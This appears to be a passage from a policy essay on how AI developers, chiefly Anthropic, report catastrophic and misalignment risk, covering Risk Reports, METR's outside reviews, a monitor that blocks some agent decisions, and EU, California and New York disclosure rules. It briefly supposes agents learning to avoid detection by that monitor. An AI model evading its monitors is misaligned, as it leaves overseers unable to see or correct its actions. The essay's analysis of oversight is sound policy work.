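Thresholds work only if tests can show when a model has crossed them. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that the tests of autonomy were saturated and that the company was relying on general impressions. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic could cite consistent findings from outside testers. But METR (2026), which tested that model before its release, stressed that it was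 not verifying compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic also had a chance to edit METR's summary.

### Risk reports in words

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It now publishes Risk Reports, which assess the danger from its models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out the safeguards it plans to build. The roadmaps don't project capability or risk. According to Fortune (2026), the new policy commits Anthropic to transparency and to matching rivals' safety efforts, but leaves it much less constrained by its own rules.

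The published conclusions about risk are in words, not numbers. In its July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called the overall alignment risk (the danger from models that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) "very low". In September it called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", citing its August Risk Report. The two phrases may cover slightly different things, so they don't prove that the risk has risen. But if it has, nobody outside the company can tell whether it grew by a tenth or tenfold. A regulator that capped the risk at 1 percent a month couldn't tell whether a "low" risk was within the cap.

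The public version of the August report was also incomplete. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR read both it and a private version, along with other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". For the February report, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a non-public supplement, which included some results of Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. Outside reviewers who see non-public material can correct a misleading impression, but in the August case the correction came more than two months later.

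Anthropic publishes some numbers that a risk model could use. In a sample week in July, about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure is conservative because when compute helped safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. The 5 percent in Gan's model is a share of all compute, including what serves customers, and Anthropic's safety share measured that way may be lower than 5 percent.

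Anthropic also reports that an automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions in August. Plotted over time, this rate would be hard to interpret as a risk curve. It would rise if the agents behaved worse, if the monitor became stricter, or if Anthropic gave the agents more sensitive work. It would fall if the agents learned to avoid detection.

### Duties to forecast

The European Union comes closest to asking developers for a forecast. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Developers that follow its safety chapter divide each serious risk into tiers and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain their assumptions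 and uncertainties.

This duty would fill much of the gap in the companies' own publications. A developer could write, for example, that it sees a 20 percent chance of reaching the next tier within a year and a 50 percent chance within two, and regulators could later compare this with what happened. But the duty covers only the next tier, so it doesn't require anyone to estimate a ceiling or a risk peak. The developers also choose the tiers. They send the full document to the EU's AI Office but may publish only a summary, so the public may never see the dates.

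California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. They must also send the state government summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally, which is valuable when the most capable models are unreleased. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A developer can comply with either law by describing the present accurately, without estimating when its models will become more dangerous.
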